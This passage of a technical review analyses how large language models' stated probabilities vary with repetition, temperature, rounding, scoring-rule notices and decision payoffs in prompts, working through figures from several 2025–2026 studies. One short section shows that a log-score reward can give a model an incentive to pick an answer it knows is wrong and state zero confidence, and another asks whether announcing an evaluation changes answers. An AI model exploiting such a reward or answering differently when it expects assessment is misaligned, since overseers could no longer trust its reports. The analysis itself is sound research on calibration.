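Asking for an explanation sometimes raised the variance. GPT-5.4-nano gave "impossible" a number near zero in some replies, 50 in others and 90 in at least one, where it had reversed the scale. The small open model gpt-oss-20b sometimes strayed from the task on "certain" and "almost certain". In one reply it estimated how likely anyone was to type the prompt's exact words, and answered 1. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, which hardly varied elsewhere, became much less consistent on "possible". The researchers suggest that explaining the answer brought out the two meanings of "possible", but ten replies per word were too few to test whether the answers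 formed two clusters.

The explanations may not have caused these changes. The second prompt asked for a structured reply with a "number" field followed by a "reason" field, so a model that filled them in that order wrote its number before its explanation. Unless the model also did some hidden reasoning first, the longer instructions or the new format must have caused the changes.

### Where the variation comes from

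Temperature is the source of variation that users know best. If an answer has probability p at temperature 1, its probability at temperature T is proportional to p^(1/T). In the earlier example, where a model writes "0.30", "0.35" and "0.40" with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the spread at temperature 1 is 0.044. At temperature 0.2, the model writes "0.30" about 92% of the time, the spread falls to 0.026, and the average drops from 0.34 to 0.31. Two studies that use different temperatures may therefore report different averages for the same model and prompt.

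Users can't see some of the settings behind a model's answers. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) tested recent models such as Claude Sonnet 5.5 through commercial interfaces and could not fully observe the providers' instructions to the models, sampling controls or random seeds. In a follow-up, requests for gpt-oss-120b switched automatically to a second hosting company whenever the first was overloaded. The logs didn't record which company had answered, so Jhang treats the two as a composite and doesn't claim that they ran identical versions. A model name can also point to different versions over time. In the main runs of *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the researchers requested the "latest" version of a model called Jev without logging which version replied, so they ran a separate stability study in which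 they did log it.

Computers also round as they calculate, so the order of additions can change the result. With four significant digits, 1000 + 0.4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1000 + 0.8 rounds to 1001. Such differences are tiny in a language model, but they can change which token ranks first when two have almost equal scores. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) lists this rounding alongside random sampling and unannounced model updates, and recommends repeating prompts even at temperature zero.

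Written reasoning can magnify these small differences. Suppose a model answers the same question about a student many times. Half of its replies focus on her failed courses and end at 0.50, and the other half focus on her re-enrolment and end at 0.30, so the standard deviation is 0.10. The token probabilities from a single reply would show hardly any of this uncertainty, because once the reasoning is written, the model may put nearly all its probability on one number. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) repeated reasoning tests 30 times and found that different models' scores overlapped so much that comparing a single run of each could reverse their ranking.

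A repetition study can also miss real variation. *A Black-Box Procedure for LLM Confidence in Critical Applications*, a forum post by an engineering manager, reports an experiment that at first left the chatbots' memory feature on, which made the answers artificially consistent across sessions. Asking for several estimates in one reply doesn't measure repetition spread either, because the model writes each estimate with the earlier ones in its context. Jhang asked a model for the probability that a keen hiker and birdwatcher drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club, and it answered 2%. In a separate call that requested five weighted estimates, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with a weighted average of 1.9%.

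### Why round numbers look stable

Language models tend to state a small set of numbers. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, cites a study by Xiong and colleagues in which stated confidence was mostly between 80% and 100% and mostly a multiple of five. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, the researchers gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked separately what number that word stood for. GPT-5.4 picked nearly the same word each time it was given the same number, but its final answers took only nine values in 150 trials. Even with nine ideally placed values, the average error would be at least 25/9, or about 2.8 points, and the actual error was 5.0.

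A coarse grid can hide noise or exaggerate it. For example, a model's underlying estimate might vary along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the model might round it to the nearest 0.10 before answering. If the estimate centres on 0.30, five replies will all be 0.30 about 94% of the time. If it centres on 0.35 with the same noise, each reply is equally likely to be 0.30 or 0.40, and the standard deviation of the replies is 0.05. Rounding can also hide the effect of a prompt change. If adding a sentence about costs raised the estimate from 0.30 to 0.32, about 93% of replies would still be 0.30 and the average would rise by less than 0.01. Real models may not round a finer estimate in this way, but anyone who sees only a model's answers on a coarse grid faces the same problem.

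*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* shows that yes/no verdicts can stay nearly constant while the probabilities behind them vary. Jev returns a probability that a piece of text meets a criterion, which is then converted to a verdict. When the same version of Jev judged each case five times, only 4% to 36% of cases received identical probabilities every time, depending on how the researchers posed the question. Yet on RiceChem, one of the test sets, only about 3% of the verdicts ever changed, all in cases where the average probability was within 0.1 of one half.

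### Repeated forecasts of real events

Forecasting is closer to what users of stated probabilities need. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) averaged ten independent forecasts per question from GPT-5.1 combined with Perplexity, a search service. It also tested coherence: whether probabilities summed to one for an event and its negation, and for a *partition*, a set of mutually exclusive outcomes of which one must happen.

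Averaging ten runs removes 90% of the part of a squared error that comes from random variation between runs, and leaves the rest unchanged. Dividing the drop in error by 0.9 therefore estimates how much of the original error came from that variation. The last column gives this estimate for the paper's figures, assuming both coherence errors are squared distances from the required sum.

| Squared error | One run | Average of ten runs | Share due to repetition |
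|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.152 | 0.142 | 7% |
| Negations | 0.047 | 0.011 | 85% |
| Partitions | 0.224 | 0.176 | 24% |

The noise part of the Brier score is 0.011, which is the average squared spread across repetitions. Its square root, about 0.105, is a typical spread for these forecasts, so answers of 0.30 and 0.40 to the same question would be normal. Some of that spread may come from the search service returning different pages, in which case the evidence changed slightly between repetitions.

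Averaging ten runs removed most of the incoherence between the probabilities of an event and its negation, because most of it was noise. About three quarters of the partition error was systematic, so no amount of averaging would remove that part. Averaging infinitely many forecasts would lower the Brier score only to about 0.141, hardly better than averaging ten.

Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, found a similar limit on 1,614 questions from two forecasting platforms, Metaculus and Polymarket. Averaging ten forecasts improved the Brier score of the open model Qwen3-32B from 0.158 to 0.143, and that of Llama 3.3 70B from 0.157 to 0.151. The single forecasts were generated at temperature zero, so part of the gain may come from replacing the most likely answer with an average. The models were also overconfident, and repetition did little to correct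 this. Averaging three forecasts from Claude Sonnet 4 reduced its calibration error only from 0.104 to 0.100. Averaging cannot remove a bias that every reply shares, and detecting such a bias requires outcomes. Platt scaling, which fits a correction curve to past forecasts and their outcomes, reduced the error to 0.034 without any repetition.

### Whether spread predicts error

Variation across repeated answers could still help flag unreliable ones. If a model has learned a fact well, different lines of reasoning should lead it to the same answer, whereas its guesses should vary. Dai and colleagues ranked their questions by the variance of repeated forecasts and found that the Brier score tended to rise with variance, meaning the forecasts got worse. Variance was less good at separating good forecasts from bad ones among the most uncertain questions. The models' stated confidence in their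 forecasts was a much noisier guide.

*A Black-Box Procedure for LLM Confidence in Critical Applications* reports an even closer relationship between stability and accuracy for numerical answers. Its author asked four models for the total playing time in a season of each of eight sports leagues, repeating each question five times in each of two runs. He measured stability as one minus the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean. Across 64 sets of five answers, stability accounted for 94% of the variance in average accuracy, while the models' stated confidence was uninformative. Gemini 3 Flash stated at least 90% confidence in answers that were off by almost 30%.

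If an event has true probability t, and a model's answers have mean m and standard deviation s, the expected squared distance between one answer and t is (m − t)² + s². A single answer is therefore typically off by at least s, even if the mean is accurate. But a small standard deviation doesn't guarantee a small error, because m can be far from t.

These correlations are weaker evidence that spread predicts error than they appear. In the sports experiment, part of the correlation is arithmetic, because when most answers are right, a wrong answer lowers both average accuracy and stability. For example, if four of five answers are right and the fifth is 30% too low, average accuracy is 94% and stability is 86%. If the fifth is 60% too low, they fall to 88% and 70%.

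Even perfectly calibrated forecasts have higher expected Brier scores near 0.5. The expected score is 0.25 for a forecast of 0.50 and 0.0475 for one of 0.05. If answers also vary most near 0.5, as Zhu and Griffiths found, their variance will predict the Brier score even when it adds no information beyond the forecast. A fairer test would be to compare questions with the same average forecast and see whether those with more spread have worse Brier scores.

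Ramdowar (2026), in *When AI Advisors Agree*, examined 928 forecasts of asset returns that his company's system had made with Google's Gemini models. Each forecast combined seven prompts representing different styles of investing, so the spread came from changes of prompt as well as from sampling. The average error was 10.3 percentage points in the quarter of cases with the most agreement and 21.1 in the quarter with the least. Predicting no change in price gave similar errors in the same groups, 9.9 and 21.2. The prompts disagreed about volatile assets, which are hard for anyone to forecast, and choosing the assets with the steadiest past prices identified low-error forecasts better than agreement did. Disagreement can still help someone decide which forecasts to double-check, but the level of agreement doesn't show that the model's forecast is better than a simple rule.

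A small spread is much easier to misread. Some of the worst outliers in the sports experiment came from the least-known leagues, where a model's answers were stable because it guessed the number of games and guessed too high every time. The way a provider runs a model can also make its answers perfectly stable. In *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026), which tests how well models judge their own performance, some models, including Claude Opus, returned identical text in all 40 repetitions. The paper calls this "code-stability" and distinguishes it from agreement between different versions of a test.

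At temperature zero, any model's answers can show almost no spread across repetitions, whether they are right or wrong. The spread then can't be used to detect errors, and the answers still depend on the prompt.

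## Experiments that tell the model how it will be scored

Announcing a proper scoring rule in the prompt should not change a model's average stated probability. Yamin, Tang and colleagues tested this on medical questions in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, a paper mainly about whether models' stated probabilities match their actions. The first version, from February 2026, compares a standard prompt with three altered ones. The main text of the newest version discusses only the altered prompt that announces squared-error scoring, and it reaches the same conclusion about that prompt as the first version.

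### The patients and the prompts

Two of the four tasks used real records. In the first, the models estimated the chance that a patient had moderate or worse structural heart disease, meaning damage to the heart's muscle or valves. The cases came from more than 100,000 patient visits at Columbia University Medical Center, and the descriptions included age, sex, hospital setting and heart measurements. In the second, the models estimated the chance of diabetes or prediabetes from answers to a US telephone health survey. The other two tasks concerned fever and colic in children, and their cases came from two *Bayesian networks* (systems of linked probabilities) that a specialist in paediatric medicine had built.

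Each task had 200 cases, and the researchers repeated each question five times. They tested GPT-5 at its minimal and high reasoning settings, DeepSeek-R1, which also reasons before it answers, and Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model with no separate reasoning stage.

The standard prompt describes the patient in one sentence and asks for only two numbers, the probability of "No" and the probability of "Yes". The squared-error prompt puts a notice before the same question. The notice begins with "IMPORTANT" and tells the model that its estimates will be evaluated by mean squared error. It defines the loss as the squared difference between the estimate and the true outcome, and asks for the model's best probability estimate. The absolute-error prompt has the same notice, but names and defines absolute error. The Bayesian prompt instead tells the model to consider how common the condition is in the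 general population and then update on the evidence about the patient.

All four prompts include the same sample reply, which gives 0.50 to both answers. The sample may pull estimates towards 0.50, but it doesn't by itself explain a difference between prompts.

### What changed

The table gives each model's repetition spread under the standard prompt and the RMSE between the standard prompt and each altered one. All figures are averages over the four tasks and come from the first version of the paper. The row that combines GPT-5 at minimal reasoning with DeepSeek-R1 is the average of the two, calculated from the overall means.

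| Model | Repetition spread | RMSE, squared-error notice | RMSE, absolute-error notice | RMSE, Bayesian instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0.063 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 | 0.101 | 0.102 | 0.102 | 0.171 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.097 | 0.218 | 0.217 | 0.266 |
| Mean of all four | 0.097 | 0.123 | 0.121 | 0.187 |

Llama's repetition spread is ordinary, but its answers changed far more than the other models' did when a notice about scoring was added. The contrast is greatest on the diabetes task. Llama's repetition spread there was 0.040, the smallest of any model on any task, but its RMSE under the squared-error notice was 0.252, the largest under that notice and about six times the spread. Someone who only repeated the standard diabetes question would have concluded that Llama's estimates were unusually dependable.

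The diabetes task doesn't account for the whole effect. On the other three tasks, Llama's spread averaged about 0.116, and its RMSE when told it would be scored by squared error averaged about 0.207.

### Is the change larger than the noise?

Yamin, Tang and colleagues conclude that the squared-error notice produced deviations "comparable" to those from ordinary repetition for every model except Llama. Whether the notice affected the other three models depends on how the researchers calculated the deviations, which their paper describes inconsistently. The formula in the method section compares single replies, pairing the first reply to one prompt with the first reply to the other, and so on, but the caption of the results table describes a comparison of averages. The noise floor is 1.41 times the spread of repeated replies if single replies are compared, but only 0.63 times that spread if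 averages of five are compared.

The figures suggest that the researchers compared averages rather than single replies. Differences between single replies would include all of the noise in replies to the standard prompt, so the RMSE could hardly be smaller than the spread. For GPT-5 at high reasoning, the two scoring notices have RMSEs of 0.070 and 0.063, both below the spread of 0.089. The combined figure for GPT-5 at minimal reasoning and DeepSeek-R1 is 0.102, also well below the minimum of 0.143 for single replies. Averages of five replies can produce all of these figures.

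If we assume averages, the prompt shift is approximately √(RMSE² − floor²). For GPT-5 at high reasoning under the squared-error notice, this is √(0.070² − 0.056²), or about 0.04.

| Model | Noise floor | Shift, squared-error notice | Shift, absolute-error notice | Shift, Bayesian instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.056 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 | 0.064 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
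| Llama 4 Scout | 0.061 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

The typical shift under the squared-error notice is also about 0.08 for GPT-5 at minimal reasoning and DeepSeek-R1 separately. A shift of that size could change the college's decision about whether to support a student, since it could move an estimate from 0.05 to 0.13, across the decision threshold of 0.091.

These figures are approximate, and the smaller ones depend on two assumptions. The first is that the altered prompt has the same repetition spread as the standard one. If the squared-error notice increased the spread of GPT-5's answers at high reasoning by 50%, the floor would rise to 0.072 and the whole RMSE could be noise. If the notice removed all variation, the floor would fall to 0.040 and the implied shift would be about 0.06.

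The second assumption is that the spread is similar from case to case. The noise floor depends on the average *squared* spread, which is larger than the square of the average spread when some cases vary more than others. Suppose GPT-5 at high reasoning gave the same probability every time for half of the patients and had a spread of 0.178 on the rest. The average spread would still be 0.089, but the noise floor would be 0.080, again above the RMSE. Averaging over four tasks adds some error of the same kind.

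| Assumption about the noise | GPT-5, high reasoning | GPT-5, minimal reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same spread for both prompts and all cases | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Spread 50% larger under the notice | 0 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Half of the cases never vary | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Both of these complications | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |

So Llama's shift is real under any plausible assumption about the noise. On the diabetes task, it is about 0.25 whether the researchers compared averages or single replies. GPT-5 at minimal reasoning and DeepSeek-R1 most likely shifted moderately, but the table doesn't establish this. For GPT-5 at high reasoning, the data fit a small shift or none. "Comparable to repetition" fairly describes the raw figures, but it isn't evidence that the notice had no effect.

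A researcher can avoid most of this guesswork by sending the standard prompt another five times, averaging the new replies and computing the RMSE between the two batches. This RMSE is the noise floor for the standard prompt, including the effects of round numbers and of cases that vary more than others. Doing the same for the scoring prompt would show whether the notice changed the spread.

### Why the two losses gave such similar results

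Squared error rewards a model for stating its actual belief, while absolute error rewards it for answering 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. If a model's beliefs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, moving each one to the nearer end would produce an RMSE of about 0.29. GPT-5 at high reasoning shifted by only about 0.03 when told it would be scored on absolute error, so it almost certainly wasn't minimising that loss, unless nearly all of its estimates were already close to 0 or 1.

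Llama shifted just as much under squared error, which gives no reason to shift at all, so its shift of 0.21 is, despite its size, weak evidence of a partial move towards the ends.

Two equal RMSEs don't prove that the answers were the same, since one notice could have raised an estimate by 0.20 and the other lowered it by 0.20. Another set of results makes this less likely. The researchers also computed the true probability for each case from the records or the Bayesian network, and measured the RMSE between these values and each model's answers:

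| Model | Standard | Squared-error notice | Absolute-error notice | Bayesian instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.224 | 0.242 | 0.244 | 0.237 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.227 | 0.214 | 0.216 | 0.278 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.219 | 0.222 | 0.218 | 0.273 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.343 | 0.339 | 0.341 | 0.278 |

Both scoring notices made GPT-5 less accurate at minimal reasoning and more accurate at high reasoning. For every model, the errors under the two notices differ by less than 0.005. The simplest explanation is that the models responded to what the notices have in common, and the formula had little effect.

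Both notices open with a word in capitals, mention an evaluation, use technical language and ask for a "best probability estimate". The request for a best estimate weakens the test of absolute error, because a model could reasonably take it as an instruction to report its honest belief regardless of the loss function.

The experiment has no control prompt of the same length, so it can't show which part of the notice matters. One control could begin with "IMPORTANT" and explain in three sentences how the hospital stores the estimates. If Llama's answers also shifted by 0.21 after that notice, scoring would not be the cause. Another control could announce an evaluation without naming a rule. If only the prompts that mention an evaluation changed the answers, the likely cause would be the idea of being assessed.

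The RMSE also doesn't show the direction of the shifts, because it has no sign. Llama may have moved towards 0.5, as the students in the urn experiment by Danz and colleagues tended to do, or it may have become more extreme. The accuracy figures show only that the shifts hardly changed the overall error, so Llama must have become more accurate on some patients and less accurate on others, or moved from one side of the true value to the other.

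Llama's results on diabetes also raise the question of what counts as its "belief", since a model can be highly consistent within each prompt yet give probabilities that differ by 0.25 between prompts for the same patients. In the blog post *do llms have beliefs*, Wilder, one of the paper's co-authors, argues that it is useful to attribute beliefs to a system if its behaviour is coherent enough for those beliefs to predict what it will do. He leaves open whether the beliefs belong to the model alone, the model with particular instructions, or the model with a whole conversation. When different prompts produce answers that no single rational agent could give, one option is to treat the model as simulating several agents with different beliefs. On that view, the squared-error notice might have led Llama to answer as a different kind of forecaster.

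A change of persona would explain how a model's probabilities can vary little on repetition but shift a lot when the prompt changes. It wouldn't make either probability more trustworthy, and a user who wants one probability for one patient would still have to choose between them. The experiment recorded only the probabilities, so it provides no independent evidence that the notice changed the model's persona.

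All of the models date from 2025, so the sizes of these shifts shouldn't be applied to current systems. GPT-5's implied shift was 0.04 at high reasoning and 0.08 at minimal, which suggests that more reasoning may reduce the effect. This is a better comparison than the one with Llama, which differs from GPT-5 in size, training and much else. But the noise floor is too uncertain for the two settings to establish a trend.

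### The instruction to reason as a Bayesian

The Bayesian prompt changed the stated probabilities of every group of models more than either scoring notice did. Its RMSE of 0.141 for GPT-5 at high reasoning is well above the noise floor, even after allowing for both complications from the sensitivity table. This doesn't violate prize independence, because the prompt mentions no prize or penalty, and an estimate that properly accounts for how common a disease is may be better than a hasty one.

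If the instruction had led to better reasoning, the new estimates should have been closer to the true probabilities. Yamin, Tang and colleagues conclude that they weren't, citing an average error of 0.26 for the Bayesian prompt and 0.23 for each of the others. Averaging the figures for individual models instead gives about 0.27 for the Bayesian prompt and 0.25 for the other three, so the Bayesian prompt is still the worst on average but by a smaller margin.

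The average also combines results that went in opposite directions. The Bayesian instruction increased the error of GPT-5 at high reasoning and of DeepSeek-R1 by about 0.05 each, and made GPT-5 at minimal reasoning slightly worse, but it reduced Llama's error from 0.343 to 0.278. Answering 0.50 for every patient would give an error of 0.29 if the true probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1, which is roughly how the researchers selected the heart disease cases. Llama's standard answers may therefore have been worse than a constant guess, and its answers with the Bayesian instruction about as accurate as one.

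Llama probably didn't improve by working through Bayes' rule, because the prompt allowed it only two lines with a number in each, and it had no hidden stage in which to calculate. The instruction may have moved overly high or low estimates towards more moderate values. The models that could reason at length, and so had the best opportunity to follow the instruction, got worse.

One possible reason is that the prompt tells the model to start from the frequency of the condition in the general population, but the patients in the heart disease records had all had both an electrical recording of the heart and an ultrasound scan. Doctors often order such scans because they suspect a problem. Suppose 5% of the general population and 40% of the people sent for a scan have the disease, and a test result is three times as likely in people with the disease as in people without it. The result raises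 the odds of disease from 1:19 to 3:19 (a probability of 0.14) for someone from the general population, and from 2:3 to 6:3 (a probability of 0.67) for someone sent for a scan. Both calculations apply Bayes' rule correctly, but the second is the right one for these records because every patient in them had a scan.

A model that followed the instruction carefully could have become less accurate because it started from the wrong base rate. If so, the prompt suggested which population the patient came from as well as asking for better reasoning. The diabetes survey covers the general population, so this problem should be much smaller there. Comparing the Bayesian prompt's effect on the two tasks, or replacing "general population" with "patients at this hospital", would test this explanation.

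### Scoring rules in forecasting

Forecasting researchers routinely use scoring rules. They can compute the score after the model has answered, use the rule as a reward during training, or announce the rule in the prompt, and only the last of these resembles this experiment.

Prophet Arena, a forecasting benchmark described in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), computes Brier scores from the models' forecasts and the outcomes. This scoring can affect the forecasts only if the prompt or the training has already referred to it. Announcing it might be fairer, because people in forecasting tournaments usually know how they will be scored, but the medical results suggest that a notice could affect models differently and even change their ranking. With the standard prompt, GPT-5 was slightly more accurate at minimal reasoning (0.224) than at high reasoning (0.227). With the squared-error notice, the order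 reversed and the gap widened, to 0.242 at minimal reasoning and 0.214 at high. The first gap is small enough to be chance, so these results don't prove that a notice reorders models, but they are a reason to report the exact prompt along with the scores.

Training connects the model to the scoring rule much more strongly than telling it the rule does. The training software scores the model's forecasts against real outcomes and uses the scores to adjust the model's internal settings. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) compared five proper scoring rules used in this way on yes/no questions about real events. All five reward honest reporting in theory, but the resulting models differed in their calibration and in which probabilities they tended to use. Their overall accuracy was more similar. The model trained on the Brier score had the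 lowest Brier score, while the one trained on the *log score*, the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred, had the lowest calibration error.

The rules can have different effects because they penalise the same mistake differently. Reporting 0.46 when the belief is 0.50 and reporting 0.01 when the belief is 0.05 are both errors of 0.04, and each adds 0.0016 to the expected squared error. With natural logarithms, the first worsens the expected log score by about 0.003 and the second by about 0.041, or 13 times as much. Training on the log score therefore penalises false near-certainty much more heavily than training on squared error does. This may help explain the better calibration that Turtel and colleagues found, though other features of the training could also matter.

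Their study shows that proper scoring rules are not always interchangeable as rewards. We can't predict from it how an already trained model will respond to a sentence about one of those rules. A model could learn to forecast well under the Brier score without ever seeing the words "Brier score", and naming the rule in the prompt might then affect it no more than any other added text.

Stated confidence adds a complication, because the model chooses the answer that it is rating. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) examines training rewards that add a point for a correct answer to a score for the stated confidence. If an answer has a probability p of being correct and the model reports p honestly, the expected reward with the Brier score is

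p[1 − (1 − p)²] + (1 − p)(−p²) = p².

This rises with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and then rating it honestly. With the log score, honest reporting is still the best policy for any given answer, but the choice of answer can go wrong. Using natural logarithms and giving the two parts equal weight, the expected reward is

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

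At p = 0.5 this is −0.19, and at p = 0 it is zero. A model would score higher, on average, by giving an answer it knew was wrong and stating a confidence of 0 than by giving one with an even chance of being right. A scoring rule that is proper for the confidence can therefore give the model an incentive to choose a worse answer. If the stated confidence changes when a prompt announces such a reward, researchers need to check whether the answer has changed too, because confidence in a different answer can reasonably differ.

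A squared-error rule describes what users need rather indirectly, even when it is perfectly understood. Suppose a decision maker acts whenever the stated probability q exceeds a threshold c, and that acting needlessly brings a loss of 2c while failing to act when needed brings a loss of 2(1 − c). These losses make c the correct threshold. If c is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average loss equals the squared error, which is q² when the event doesn't happen and (1 − q)² when it does. Telling a model that it will be scored by squared error therefore gives it the same incentives as telling it that someone will use its answer to make a decision with unknown losses.

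A better average score may not help with a real decision, which has particular costs. *Probability Contracts* (2026) examines this using two answers, p and p′, obtained by asking about the same event in two ways. Averaging them lowers the expected squared error by (p − p′)²/4 compared with picking one at random. For Llama's answers with and without the squared-error notice, the reduction would be about 0.012, roughly a tenth of its squared error against the true probabilities. But when *Probability Contracts* compared the costs of the resulting decisions on its original set of five costs, averaging did worse than a random pick in 3 of 20 combinations of model configuration and cost.

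In the student example, averaging the answers to two prompts can reduce the expected squared error but lead to worse decisions than picking one answer at random. Suppose the true chance of dropping out is 0.06, the standard prompt gives 0.06 and a prompt with a scoring notice gives 0.20. The average, 0.13, has a squared error of 0.0049, half the expected squared error of a random pick. But if the threshold for offering support is 0.091, the right choice is not to offer it. A random pick leads to that choice half the time, while the average always leads to the wrong one because it is above the threshold.

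## Experiments that put decision payoffs in the prompt

Most people who ask for a probability have a decision to make and may well describe it in the prompt. Yamin and colleagues tested whether describing the decision changes the probability the model states. They took ten cases from each of 20 public datasets, on subjects such as loan defaults, machine failures, spam and heart disease, and turned each record into a short description of the evidence about a yes/no event. The student who may drop out is one of these 200 cases.

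The experiments used six small open models: Gemma 4 with about 5, 8 and 12 billion parameters, and Qwen3.5 with 2, 4 and 9 billion. Organisations use models of this size when their data must stay on their own computers, or when a larger model would be too slow or expensive.

### One student, two conversations

The prompt gives the model the role of academic advisor, followed by a student's record. The model then states the probability that the student will drop out. Suppose the reference belief, averaged over five replies, is 0.35.

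In a fresh session, the prompt contains the same record followed by a paragraph about costs. Academic support costs 100 and prevents the loss of 1,100 that the college would bear if the student dropped out. The decision threshold is therefore 100/1,100, again about 0.091. The model ends its reply with a probability and then a choice, INTERVENE or HOLD.

If the model writes 0.55 and HOLD, the belief distortion is 0.20. The choice is also inconsistent with the stated probability, because at 0.55 holding back costs 605 on average and support costs 100. A model can make either mistake without the other. A reply of 0.55 and INTERVENE contains only the distortion, and a reply of 0.35 and HOLD contains only the bad choice. Yamin and colleagues therefore judge each choice by the probability in the same reply, even if that probability has shifted.

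They repeated this with five pairs of costs, with thresholds of 0.091, 0.167, 0.5, 0.833 and 0.909, and described each pair in eight ways:

| Framing | The choice when the threshold is 0.091 |
|---|---|
| Intervention | Pay 100 for support, or lose 1,100 if she drops out |
| Insurance | Pay a premium of 100, or bear a loss of 1,100 if she drops out |
| Betting | Stake 100 to win 1,000 if she drops out, or decline |
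| Trading | Pay 100 for a contract that makes a profit of 1,000 if she drops out, or pass |
| Contingency | Take a flat fee of 100, or be paid 1,100 only if she drops out |
| Holdout | Sell an asset for 100 today, or receive 1,100 for it only if she drops out |
| Loss ratio | Wrongly holding back is ten times as costly as wrongly acting |
| Utility ratio | Rightly acting earns ten times as much as rightly holding back |

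Using each combination of the 200 cases, five cost pairs and eight framings twice gives 16,000 decision prompts. Each model answered all of them under three conditions: giving only the final answer, reasoning step by step first, and reasoning step by step after reading worked examples with other numbers.

### How far the probabilities moved

The belief distortion beyond the noise floor was 0.16 to 0.24 with direct answers, depending on the model, and 0.10 to 0.27 with step-by-step reasoning or worked examples. Round numbers and sampling can't plausibly explain shifts this large. A shift of 0.20 could move a student's probability from 0.05 to 0.25, past two of the five thresholds.

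The models were also bad at acting on the probabilities they had just stated. When answering directly, each model contradicted its stated probabilities in between a quarter and a half of its choices, compared with half for random choices, and larger models were hardly better. Step-by-step reasoning helped the more capable models most, and contradictions fell to between 5% and 8% of choices for the largest Gemma and the two larger Qwen models. The other three models still contradicted themselves on 15% to 50% of items with reasoning or worked examples.

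Models that applied the payoffs correctly didn't always keep their beliefs stable. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model made few bad choices when it reasoned step by step, but its beliefs were still somewhat distorted, and later training reduced that distortion. Step-by-step prompting preserved beliefs roughly as well as step-by-step training did, but only in the largest model of each family.

Yamin and colleagues don't report the direction of the shifts. They average absolute differences over all five cost pairs, and different patterns could produce the same average. Suppose the reference belief is 0.35. A model that exaggerates the probability of whichever outcome is costlier to miss might state 0.55 when a missed dropout is the costlier error and 0.15 when unnecessary support is. Another model might state 0.55 whatever the costs, perhaps because any request for a decision makes the situation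 sound serious. Both have an average distortion of 0.20, but only the first model's answer depends on the costs. Averaging the signed changes separately for each cost pair would distinguish the two patterns, and the experiment has 3,200 prompts per pair in each condition for doing so.

### What else changed along with the payoffs

In four of the framings, a shift in the model's estimate doesn't necessarily violate prize independence, because the framing may contain evidence about how likely a dropout is. A bookmaker who will pay out 1,000 against a stake of 100 breaks even if the chance of a dropout is 0.091, so his offer suggests that he considers a dropout unlikely. It could be reasonable for a model to lower its estimate from 0.35 towards 0.091 after reading those odds. An insurer's premium, the price of a contract and a buyer's cash offer can be informative in the same way.

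The direction of the shifts would also help show whether the stakes distort a model's belief or the model treats the price as evidence. When the threshold is 0.091, missing the event is the worse error, so distortion by the stakes should raise the model's stated probability. A model that treats the price as evidence should move towards 0.091, which in most cases means lowering its probability. No outside party sets a price in the intervention framing or the two ratio framings, so distortion in those would be stronger evidence of a real failure. Yamin and colleagues don't report the untrained models' distortion separately for each framing.

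The wording of the question also changed. The evidence-only prompt contains an explicit question about the probability of the event. The full decision templates end with an answer form that has lines for "Probability" and "Decision", without that question, although an abridged example in the paper includes it. When a model answers directly, the "Probability" line could mean the chance that the student drops out, the chance that she does so after receiving support, or the chance that the model's decision is right. The step-by-step instruction specifies the probability that the event occurs, and distortion was still 0.10 or more in that condition, so the ambiguity can't be the whole explanation. It may have inflated the figures for direct answers.

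The main experiment adds payoffs, action names and the request for a decision to the prompt together, so it can't show which of them changes the stated probability. A second task by Yamin and colleagues comes close to separating them. They removed one or both costs from half of the items and substituted irrelevant sentences of similar length, such as one saying that the college logs a review of held cases within 30 days. The model had to state a probability, identify any missing cost, and make a decision only if it had both costs.

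Items with both costs removed still include the action names and the general setting. Suppose the reference belief is 0.35, and the average stated probability is 0.50 without the costs and 0.55 with them. The costs would then account for 0.05 of the 0.20 shift, and the decision setting for the other 0.15. Items with one cost missing could show which way each cost moves the estimate. A model given only the cost of a missed dropout might raise its estimate, and one given only the cost of unnecessary support might lower it.

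The published distortion figures for this task pool all the items, so they don't isolate the effect of payoffs. The data should be enough to compare items with and without stated costs, since the 8,000 combinations of case, costs and framing include about 1,330 with both costs missing and 4,000 with neither missing, and the researchers intend to release the models' outputs. However, some models may have assumed costs that the prompt didn't give, which would complicate the comparison. When answering directly, the untrained models identified what was missing in only 11% to 43% of items, while a model that always answered that it had enough information would have scored 50%.

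### Training a model to keep its number

Yamin and colleagues tried to fix both failures by *fine-tuning* the model, which means training it further on examples of the replies it should give. For each case, the target probability was the model's reference belief before fine-tuning, and the target action was whichever had the lower expected cost under that belief. They wanted the model's answers to be consistent, whether or not its forecasts were accurate, so they did not use the real outcomes as targets.

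To test whether what the models learned carried over to new material, the researchers kept five of the 20 domains out of training. They also trained eight versions of each model, leaving out a different pair of framings each time. In some versions, the two missing framings were similar to each other, such as betting and trading, so the model had seen nothing like them in training. In other versions, it had trained on a framing similar to each missing one.

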